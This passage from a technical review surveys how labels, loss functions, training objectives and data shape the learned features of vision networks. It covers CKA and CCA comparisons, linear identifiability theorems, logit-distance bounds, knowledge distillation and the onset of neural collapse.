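Labels can also be meaningful but coarse. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. They kept the images, architecture and training settings the same. To create the classes, they ran the photographs through a pretrained network, found the direction along which its features varied most, and split the photographs in half at the median. Splitting along $n$ such directions gives $2^n$ classes.

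With four classes, the new network placed the four groups in separate regions of its first fully connected layer, whereas the same groups overlapped in the network that supplied the labels. Coarse labels seem to reorganise the features as well as simplify them. Mehta and Bonner tested this by reducing the features of both kinds of network to their main directions of variation. If coarse training only discarded detail, the two kinds should have matched brain recordings equally well when only a few directions were left, but they didn't.

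The features a network learns depend on what its classes distinguish as well as on how many there are. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched recordings from human and monkey visual cortex at least as well as a network trained on 1,000 classes. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixel values, the match was worse than for an untrained network. These experiments compared networks with brains, so they show that labels shape a network's features, but not how similar two networks trained on only a few classes are to each other.

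### Nine losses for the same labels

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) kept the labels the same and changed the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. All nine reward a high score for the correct class, but they restrain the scores in different ways. For example, label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below a probability of 1, cosine softmax uses only the angle between the features and each class's weight vector, and squared error pushes each logit toward a fixed number. Average accuracy was between 77.0% and 77.9% for every loss.

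The researchers then used CKA to compare 18 of the networks, two for each loss. The networks were highly similar up to about block 13 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, whichever loss they were trained with. In the later blocks, networks trained with the same loss were clearly more alike than networks trained with different losses.

The researchers also found this pattern in Inception v3, an image network whose blocks don't add their output to their input, so the ResNet design doesn't explain it.

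The penultimate features differed greatly. With ordinary softmax cross-entropy, 92.8% of the activations were non-zero. With cosine softmax, squared error and one other loss, fewer than 25% were. The losses also differed in how tightly they grouped the images of each class. Kornblith and colleagues measured this as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the features of images in the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. $R^2$ is 1 when the features of all images in a class point in the same direction, and 0 when images of the same class are no closer than images in general.

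They also tested how useful the features were for other tasks. They froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its penultimate-layer features, and measured accuracy on eight other datasets. The table gives the results for three of them: CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars (196 types of car) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog).

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation $R^2$ | CIFAR-100 (%) | Cars (%) | Pets (%) |
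|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout on penultimate features | 77.5 | 0.461 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra penalty on output weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
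| Penalty on large logits | 77.7 | 0.601 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Losses that separated the ImageNet classes more generally produced features that worked less well on other datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average accuracy on those datasets. Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes, is a partial exception. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that strongly separated features are "overfit" to the training classes rather than to the training images. When they retrained all the layers on each new dataset, the choice of loss made little difference, with average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4%. One would expect this if the losses differ mainly in their effect on the last layers, since those layers change most in retraining.

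Changing one constant in the loss can reshape the penultimate features without affecting ImageNet accuracy. Cosine softmax has a constant called the temperature, which controls how strongly differences in angle affect the probabilities. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

Class separation is closely related to the label kernel, the table of similarities computed from the class labels alone. Kornblith and colleagues describe $R^2$ as equivalent to the CKA between a network's features and its labels, if the classes are of equal size and CKA uses cosine similarities. This is not strictly true, because the two scores divide by different quantities. If one class has features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has (−1, 0) and (0, −1), $R^2$ is 0.5 but CKA is 0.71. Both scores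 reach 1 when all examples in a class share one feature vector and the class vectors are symmetrically spread. Two networks that are both close to this state must also be close to each other, so a loss that separates the classes strongly can make seed pairs more alike by bringing both networks closer to the labels.

When two networks both misclassified an image, they were also more likely to choose the same wrong class if they were trained with the same loss. Yet even the most similar pair of networks gave different predictions for 13.9% of the validation images. Combining the predictions of all eight networks trained with each loss removed much of this disagreement. The combined predictions for softmax cross-entropy and squared error, the least similar losses, differed on only 11.5% of the images. Much of the disagreement between single networks therefore comes from their random seeds and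 averages out.

### Different training objectives

A larger change is to remove the labels. Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the images themselves. SimCLR, for example, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those two copies similar features and to give copies of different images different features.

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and three with labels. The two methods' features were similar through the middle of the network and diverged rapidly in the last three of the 16 blocks.

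Each kind of network fitted its own training objective most closely in its last layers. CKA between a layer's features and the class labels rose with depth in both kinds, but in the last blocks it rose much faster in the networks trained with labels. The SimCLR networks became less sensitive to the image alterations with depth, especially in their last few layers, while the networks trained with labels showed little of this insensitivity.

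Linear classifiers trained on each layer's features became more accurate with depth under both methods, even as the SimCLR networks diverged. The features of two networks can therefore become better suited to classification while becoming less alike.

This experiment changed more than the objective, because the SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs with strong alterations and the others for 300 epochs with milder ones. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner comparison, in which ResNets trained on the same images with different targets. The images were generated to show single objects in random positions and poses against random backgrounds. Some networks estimated the object's distance, position or rotation, and others named its category.

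A network trained to estimate distance has one output, and a network trained to predict the category has 117. Yet in the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often as similar as networks trained on the same target with different seeds. The networks with different targets diverged in the last group of blocks, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found the same dependence on the target with images that combined features such as shape and texture. Across two architectures, networks trained on the same task were the most alike. Similarity depended on the feature the networks were trained to identify, even when another feature was strongly correlated with it.

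Some changes of objective affect layers much closer to the input. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) compared three self-supervised vision transformers with the same twelve-block architecture, all trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v3 and DINO learn by matching altered copies of an image, and their features differed from each other mainly in the last three blocks. MAE learns to fill in the missing parts of an image, and its features differed from those of the other two models from early on. The first quarter of MAE's layers resembled the first half of the layers in the other models, and its remaining layers resembled their second half.

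A plausible reason is that filling in pixels requires local detail all the way through the network, while naming an object or matching two copies of an image lets the network discard it. In experiments by Shekhar and colleagues, the objective mattered more than the architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer that learned by matching copies were more alike than two transformers trained with different kinds of objective. When the researchers retrained MAE with labels, class information moved into its final layer and its features became more like those of the matching methods.

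### Why late layers can both agree and diverge

The final layers differ most in these experiments because the networks have different objectives, which push those layers apart. This is consistent with separately trained networks having similar final layers when they share an objective, since a shared objective pushes those layers toward the same result.

The last layers respond most because they are closest to the loss. Only one linear map separates the penultimate features from the loss, so there is little between them to absorb a change in the objective. Early layers affect the loss only through all the layers above them, and the edges and textures they detect are useful for many different objectives.

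In the experiments of Kornblith, Grigg, Xie and their colleagues, networks with different objectives are about as similar to each other in the early layers as networks with the same objective, but much less similar in the late layers. The difference between these two similarities can grow toward the output even if networks with the same objective also become less similar with depth, as they do in most layer-by-layer measurements, as long as similarity falls faster between networks with different objectives.

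The first score can fall because a shared objective leaves some things open, such as how to arrange the images within a class, which is where Mehrer and colleagues found most of the variation between seeds. The shuffled labels are an extreme case. Networks trained on the same shuffled labels gave the same outputs on the training images, but their later hidden features differed as much as those of networks trained on different labels. So a shared objective makes late features alike only to the extent that the images and the training process lead networks to meet it in the same way.

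### Changing the training images

If the images matter this much, changing them should also affect the late layers. Results from Mehrer and colleagues and the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 suggest that training on new images of the same classes has about as much effect as changing the seed, while training on new classes makes the later layers diverge.

The variety of the training images affects the late features even when the networks aren't trained to predict what varies. Xie and colleagues trained networks to predict something other than object category, such as distance, using images with either the full range of categories or a reduced range. With more categories in the images, the late features were more similar to those of networks trained to name the category. Networks with the same target and different seeds were also more alike in the last group of blocks. The same happened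 when they varied the objects' positions instead. The exception was networks trained on rotation, whose scores varied widely.

More varied training images seem to make late features more alike because the networks learn to represent properties that are not in their targets. Networks with different targets can have these properties in common. This similarity comes from the images rather than the labels, so it is better evidence of shared learning than agreement on the trained outputs.

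Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether similarity measured on one set of images holds on another. They computed the CKA between every two of 64 trained vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that the pairs of models most alike on one dataset tend to be the most alike on the other, even if all the scores are higher or lower there.

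The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest for self-supervised models and lower for supervised ones, whose penultimate features could be very similar on photographs of pets but much less similar on ImageNet. Architecture had little effect. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised features are fitted to the training classes, so the similarity between two models depends on whether the test images contain those classes. This agrees with the loss experiments, where strongly separated features transferred poorly.

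Because these were existing models, they differed in both objective and training data, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. For example, only models trained on images paired with text had used the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues checked the result with six models covering three objectives and two architectures of matched size, and the self-supervised models again gave the most stable comparisons. This check controls for architecture and size but not for training data.

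To test the effect of the training data separately, Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The relative similarities were more stable among the Places365 networks. They suggest that a narrower kind of image leaves fewer possible solutions. The two studies measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding of Xie and colleagues that more variety makes networks more alike. A set of networks can keep the same order of similarity on every dataset without being very similar on any of them. Each correlation also rests on only six pairs, because each set had four networks.

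The models' accuracy on ImageNet also did little to predict how similar they were. Many pairs were accurate on ImageNet but dissimilar there, while on datasets of flowers or pets, accurate models were nearly always alike. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs contain more clues, such as an object's usual background, so networks can classify them accurately using different clues.

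The choice of layer may be a simpler explanation for some of the greater stability of the self-supervised models' results. Ciernik and colleagues mostly took these models' features from a layer that may be further from the training objective than a classifier's penultimate layer. SimCLR, for instance, has several extra layers between these features and its loss, and users discard those layers after training. Grigg and colleagues suggest that the extra layers act as a buffer, so the features below them don't have to fit the objective so closely. Ciernik and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but leave the test, comparing the models at other layers, to future work.

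## Theory: what equal predictions imply about the features

Networks that share labels and a loss often end up with similar late features, but experiments alone can't show whether they have to. Algebra shows that if two networks give the same probabilities for every input, and there are enough classes, their features must be the same up to an invertible linear map. Ordinary image classifiers have too few classes for this result to apply, and real networks' predictions are at best nearly equal.

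### The linear identifiability theorem

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the theorem for a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given output distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense because of the symmetries in their weights. Roeder and colleagues therefore asked instead whether the outputs determine the features up to a linear map, a property they call linear identifiability.

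Take two networks with $d$ penultimate features each and the same $K$ classes. One has features $h(x)$ and output weights $w_k$, and the other has $h'(x)$ and $w'_k$. We leave out the biases for now and suppose that $p_k(x) = p'_k(x)$ for every class and every input.

The proof starts from the ratio between the probability of class $k$ and that of class 1. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is

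$$\log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_1(x)} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot h(x)$$

The other network has the same probabilities and therefore the same ratios:

$$(w_k - w_1)\cdot h(x) = (w'_k - w'_1)\cdot h'(x)$$

This is one equation for each class other than class 1. Now pick $d$ of these classes. Let the differences $w_k - w_1$ be the columns of a $d \times d$ matrix $L$, and let $L'$ be the corresponding matrix for the other network. The $d$ equations become

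$$L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x)$$

If $L$ is invertible, we can solve for the features:

$$h(x) = A\,h'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the output weights, so the same $A$ works for every input. It is invertible if $L'$ is. The differences between output weights are related by the inverse transpose of $A$: $w_k - w_1 = (A^{-1})^\top (w'_k - w'_1)$. With biases, the same steps give $h(x) = A\,h'(x) + t$ for some constant vector $t$.

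The proof makes no assumption about the layers below the penultimate one, so it also applies to a convolutional network and a transformer that make equal predictions and have the same number of penultimate features. The mean CCA between those features would be exactly 1, but their CKA could be lower.

### Why ordinary classifiers fall short

The proof needs $d$ linearly independent weight differences, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. $K$ classes yield at most $K-1$ independent differences, so a classifier needs at least $d+1$ classes. With enough classes, Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, since randomly drawn weight vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that only one of the two networks needs checking, because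 $A$ must be invertible if that network's weight differences and features each span the whole feature space.

Language models have enough classes because each vocabulary token counts as one. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer features. Image classifiers usually have more features than classes. A ResNet-18 with 512 penultimate features and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 has at most nine independent weight differences, so its logits leave at least 503 directions free. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes has at most 999 independent differences, which leaves at least 1,049 directions free.

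The cats and dogs of the earlier worked example show what "free" means. Network A's weight vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only on unit 1, so unit 2 has no effect on the predictions. Let a new network, D, be the same as A except that the two dogs exchange their values on unit 2:

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | D, unit 1 | D, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
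| Dog 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A and D give identical probabilities for all four pictures. But D's unit 2 has zero correlation with both of A's units, and mean CCA and CKA between the networks are only 0.5. A third class with weight vector (0, 1) would add a second independent difference between class weight vectors. Two networks with equal predictions could not then differ in this way.

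The same arithmetic gives a minimum similarity for real classifiers. If two networks with 512 features and ten classes had equal logits and nothing else in common, nine canonical correlations would be 1 and the others could be 0. Mean CCA would then be 9/512, or about 0.02. For 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, it would be about 0.49. Equal predictions cannot explain any similarity above these values. Kornblith and colleagues found roughly ten shared directions, close to the nine that equal logits require.

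### What survives with too few classes

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what equal predictions determine when the diversity condition fails. Their paper is about language models, but the algebra also applies to classifiers. A direction in feature space affects the predictions only if the features vary along it and the weight differences have a component along it. Suppose the features occupy only axes 1 and 2 of a three-dimensional space, and the weight differences occupy only axes 1 and 3. Then only axis 1 affects the predictions, because the weight differences are zero on axis 2 and the features are zero on axis 3.

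In general, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the span of the features and $\mathcal{G}$ the span of the weight differences. Projecting $\mathcal{G}$ onto $\mathcal{F}$ gives a subspace $\mathcal{M}$, and the predictions depend on the features only through their component in $\mathcal{M}$. Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of $\mathcal{M}$ the model's effective complexity. For a classifier with ten classes, this dimension is at most nine, however many features the network has.

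Their theorem states that two models with equal predictions have the same effective complexity, and that their features satisfy

$$P\,h(x) = B\,P'\,h'(x)$$

where $P$ and $P'$ project each model's features onto its own subspace $\mathcal{M}$, and $B$ is an invertible map between the two subspaces. A similar equation holds for the weight differences. Together these conditions are also sufficient for equal predictions. The two models can have different numbers of features, which the earlier theorem did not allow. Outside $\mathcal{M}$, one model's features can be any distortion of the other's, including a nonlinear one.

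The paper's title refers to properties that a linear map can extract from the features, such as whether a text is in English. If such a property depends only on the directions that affect predictions, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. For an image classifier with few classes, this result applies to very few properties. One network might encode the background of a photograph in a direction that does not affect its logits. A linear classifier could then identify the background from that network's features but not from those of another network with identical predictions.

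Marconato and colleagues also point out that exact equality is an idealisation. Two models would make equal predictions if both could represent the true distribution and training found the best possible fit. But softmax with finite logits never outputs a probability of exactly 0, while some sequences of words never occur. Similarly, in image datasets with one label per picture, the ideal probabilities are 0 and 1, which softmax can't output either. Two networks can therefore keep approaching the same predictions without ever reaching them.

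### Nearly equal predictions, unrelated features

Whether the theorem survives when predictions are only nearly equal depends on how one measures the gap. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p'_k(x)}$$

averaged over inputs. It is 0 when the two networks give the same probabilities. KL divergence is closely tied to training, because the cross-entropy loss on data with one label per input is the KL divergence from those labels to the network's predictions.

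Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map turns one network's features into the other's. In the two-feature version of their construction, the weight vectors of the classes all have length $\rho$ and sit at equal angles around a circle, and the features of each class form a cluster around its weight vector. The second network has the classes in a different order around the circle, with each cluster moved along with its weight vector. Each input's features keep their length and their angle to the correct weight vector, and only the neighbours of each class change.

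For an input of class $y$ whose features have length $c$, the probability of the correct class is

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-c\rho\,(\cos\theta_y - \cos\theta_k)}}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. The features are closest in angle to their own class, so $\cos\theta_y$ is the largest of the cosines and every term of the sum shrinks as $\rho$ grows. Say that $c$ is 1 and $\cos\theta_y$ exceeds the cosine of the nearest rival by 0.5. That rival's probability is 22% of the correct class's at $\rho = 3$ and about 0.01% at $\rho = 18$. Both networks become nearly certain of the same answer, and their disagreement about which class comes second hardly counts.

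Lengthening the weight vectors doesn't move the features, so the two arrangements remain as different as before. An invertible linear map of the plane can rotate, stretch or reflect the ring of clusters, but it can't change which clusters are neighbours. The formal proof uses inputs near the boundary between two classes. In one network, the features of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary come arbitrarily close together, while in the other they stay apart, so no continuous map, and therefore no linear map, can take the first network's features to the second's.

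Nielsen and colleagues built such a pair with two-dimensional features and measured it at six lengths of the weight vectors:

| Length $\rho$ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold while mean CCA stays near zero. The same construction shows that two networks can both bring their cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have features that no linear map connects. Low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the features are linearly similar, even with enough classes for the diversity condition.

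These networks were built by hand, so they prove only that such pairs exist. To see whether training produces similar pairs, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Each used a ResNet-18 to compute only two penultimate features, so all ten classes were represented in a plane. Cats lay next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks in all ten networks, but other neighbours varied. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five networks, and frogs lay between them in four others.

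In one pair of networks, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first network and between automobiles and horses in the second. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55. This shows that trained networks can perform equally well with quite different features. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, which is large, so the pair isn't an example of the KL theorem. Having only two features is also an extreme restriction. Each class on a circle has only two neighbours, so training must leave many similar classes apart, whereas in 512 dimensions a class can be close to many others.

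### A distance that does constrain the features

KL divergence misses the rearranged clusters because it weights the disagreement about each class by that class's probability. Suppose one network gives "spaceship" a probability of $10^{-6}$ for a picture of a cat, another gives it $10^{-12}$, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other classes. This adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but the two networks' logits for "spaceship", measured relative to their other logits, differ by 13.8. The logit of an unlikely class still depends on where the features lie relative to that class's weight vector, so a measure that discounts unlikely classes loses most of the information about the arrangement.

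The 2025 paper defines a distance between two networks' predictions, based on the variance of log-probability differences, that puts an upper limit on how dissimilar their features can be. In small networks trained on an artificial task, wider networks were closer by this distance. Their features were also more similar, which is consistent with what Morcos and Kornblith found for wider image networks. For the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the distance was too large to guarantee any similarity between features.

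Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. Subtract the mean from each input's logits, call the resulting vectors $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$, and take the root mean squared difference:

$$D_{\text{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2}$$

An error of a given size in a logit counts equally for a likely and an unlikely class. For two networks with $d$ features each, they prove that

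$$\text{mean CCA} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{D_{\text{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu_d}$$

where $\mu_d$ is the $d$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one network's logits. In other words, it is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the $d$ directions in which they vary. When the logits are equal, mean CCA is 1, as the exact theorem requires.

The strength of the bound depends heavily on $\mu_d$. For two networks with 50 features and 100 classes whose logits typically differ by 0.2, $D_{\text{logit}}^2$ is about 4. If $\mu_d$ is 0.5, mean CCA must be at least 0.84. If $\mu_d$ is 0.05, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. This is because two networks can differ in a direction where the logits barely vary and still make almost the same predictions. In practice, the class weight vectors and the features must therefore vary appreciably in every direction, in addition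 to there being enough classes to satisfy the diversity condition.

Mean CCA doesn't check that the two networks' output weights use the features in the same way. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a second score, $D_{\text{rep}}$, from the proof of the identifiability theorem. For every choice of a reference class and $d$ others, they compute the matrix $A$ from the two networks' output weights. They then measure how far $h(x)$ is from $A\,h'(x)$, and take the root mean square over all choices and inputs. This score is zero only if the two networks have equal predictions, and it obeys

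$$D_{\text{rep}} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2d}{K-1}}\;\frac{D_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices $L$. The result requires every one of those matrices to be invertible, a somewhat stronger assumption than diversity.

KL divergence can also limit the logit distance if no class ever gets a very small probability. When both networks give every class a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1/3,

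$$D_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\leq\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\;\mathrm{KL}$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 190,000. With $\tau = 10^{-6}$ it is about 760 million, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared logit distance of about 76,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ is tight up to logarithmic factors. Confident classifiers routinely give some classes tiny probabilities, so in practice a small KL divergence implies almost nothing about their features.

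### Copying a teacher's predictions

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Some students minimised KL divergence from the teacher, as is usual. Others minimised either the squared differences between the logits or the absolute differences. All had enough classes for the theory to apply:

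- an artificial task with seven classes and two features
- CIFAR-100, with 50 features
- SUB, a set of generated bird images in 33 classes, with ten features

Each SUB image also has one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the bird's crest. The researchers trained the SUB teachers so that a linear classifier could read both the class and the attribute from their features. The students learned only from the teachers' class outputs. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each. "Attribute accuracy" is how accurately a linear classifier trained on the student's features predicts the attribute.

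| Data | Student minimises | Class accuracy (%) | Attribute accuracy (%) | $D_{\text{rep}}$ to teacher | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9 | – | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Absolute logit differences | 99.9 | – | 1.44 | 0.999 |
| Artificial | Squared logit differences | 99.9 | – | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0 | – | 87.6 | 0.515 |
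| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 49.2 | – | 4.56 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 49.3 | – | 0.66 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93 | 6 | 3,100 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 92 | 75 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Squared logit differences | 92 | 72 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the teachers reached 91% accuracy on classes and 92% on attributes. The KL students did slightly better than their teachers on classes, but their attribute accuracy was 6%, barely above the 3% expected from random guessing. The students that matched logits kept most of the attribute information, even without training on attribute labels. With 33 classes and only ten features, every direction in the teacher's feature space can affect the logits, so the logits can contain attribute information that the predicted class doesn't. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear classifier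 can recover a property from the teacher's features, the error of the best linear classifier for that property on the student's features is at most proportional to the squared logit distance.

On the artificial task and on SUB, the students trained to match logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Because the KL students were further from their teachers by both measures, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of logit distance at equal KL divergence. It does show that matching logits is the better way to copy a teacher's features. Nielsen and colleagues add that matching logits may be undesirable when a teacher's scores for unlikely classes are mostly noise, since the student will copy the noise too.

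These results make the similarity of seed pairs harder to explain. Such networks learn from labels, not from each other's logits, and cross-entropy only weakly constrains the scores of unlikely classes, so nothing in the theory so far guarantees that their logit distance is small. Nielsen and colleagues accept that networks trained with cross-entropy often have linearly similar features anyway, and suggest that other factors, such as the early phase of training, may be responsible. That would fit Kapoor and colleagues' finding that most alignment arises within the first epoch.

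### Extending the argument to earlier layers

All of these theorems rely on the linear map between the penultimate features and the logits. Below the penultimate layer the map to the outputs is nonlinear, and the algebra no longer works. Nelson and colleagues replace linearity with a condition on distances. Split a network into a lower part $f$, which computes the features of some intermediate layer, and an upper part $g$, which turns those features into outputs. Suppose that $g$ changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most $1+L$, whether it stretches or shrinks them. ($L$ is now a number, not the matrix of the earlier proof.) If training always leads to the same outputs, then the intermediate features of two trained networks match, after the best rotation, reflection and shift, to within

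$$\varepsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}$$

where $c$ does not depend on $L$.

When $L = 0$, both upper parts preserve distances exactly and produce the same outputs, so the two networks' intermediate features are rigid copies of those outputs, and therefore of each other. This rules out stretching, which the linear identifiability theorem allows. But the guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows. A 1% distortion allows an error of $0.14c$, and a 10% distortion allows $0.46c$.

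Classifiers seem unlikely to meet this condition. Their upper layers map many different pictures of cats to nearly the same logits, so they shrink the distances between those pictures' features. If the features of an intermediate layer vary in more directions than there are independent logits, some distances must shrink to zero. Autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, are more likely to meet the condition because their reconstructions must keep different inputs apart.

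Nelson and colleagues call the condition "difficult to test empirically". As indirect support, they note that several common training techniques push networks toward a state in which small changes keep roughly their size as they pass through the layers. They also tested the prediction directly on pairs of small autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The upper part of each network had three layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances. Each matrix was followed by a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. The distortion factor of such a network is at most $1/\alpha^3$, so the researchers could control it by changing $\alpha$. As the theorem predicts, features aligned more closely across seeds in networks with less distortion.

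This is good evidence for the mechanism in networks designed to satisfy the condition. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the limit on the distortion factor is about 1.4, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 8. An ordinary ReLU has $\alpha = 0$, which gives no limit. Nelson and colleagues measured alignment between pretrained networks, but their measurements don't show that low distortion caused it.

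## Theory: how long training gives features a common geometry

Two ten-class networks can make equal predictions and still differ in most of their feature directions, and ordinary training doesn't even guarantee that their logits are nearly equal. Long training can determine much of the feature geometry that the predictions don't, at least for the training images. If training continues after a network classifies almost every training image correctly, its penultimate features drift toward one arrangement. That arrangement depends on the labels and hardly at all on the images, so two networks that reach it have almost the same feature geometry.

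### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered this arrangement and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, subsampling some so that all classes had the same number of images. They also tried different learning rates, for a total of 480 models. They trained for 300 or 350 epochs, well into what they call the terminal phase, when the training error is practically zero but the loss is still falling.

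Let $\mu_k$ be the mean feature vector of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The centred class mean is $\mu_k - \mu_G$. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the features around their class means, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around $\mu_G$.

| Property | What training approaches | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | All training examples of a class have the same features | $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/K$, where $\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse |
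| Simplex class means | The centred class means have equal lengths and equal, maximal angles | Spread of the lengths, and average gap between the cosines and $-1/(K-1)$ |
| Self-duality | Each class's output weights are proportional to its centred mean | Squared distance between $W^\top$ and the matrix of centred class means, each scaled to norm 1 |
| Nearest class centre | The network picks the class with the closest mean | Share of test images on which this rule and the network disagree |

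Mathematicians call the arrangement of the class means a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The angle follows from a short calculation. If $K$ vectors $v_k$ of length 1 all have the same angle $\theta$ between them, then

$$0 \;\leq\; \Big\lVert \sum_k v_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\cos\theta$$

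so $\cos\theta$ cannot be less than $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes the largest possible angle is 96.4 degrees, and for a thousand it is barely more than 90.

All four measures moved toward collapse during training and continued to do so after the training error reached zero. Test accuracy also rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet, however, it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet.

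Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the output layer is the best one for the given features. For example, when the output weights are proportional to class means of equal length, the class with the highest logit is also the one with the nearest mean.

### Why the loss favours this arrangement

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simplified model of neural collapse that leaves out every layer below the output layer and treats each training example's features as numbers that training can adjust freely. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training images.

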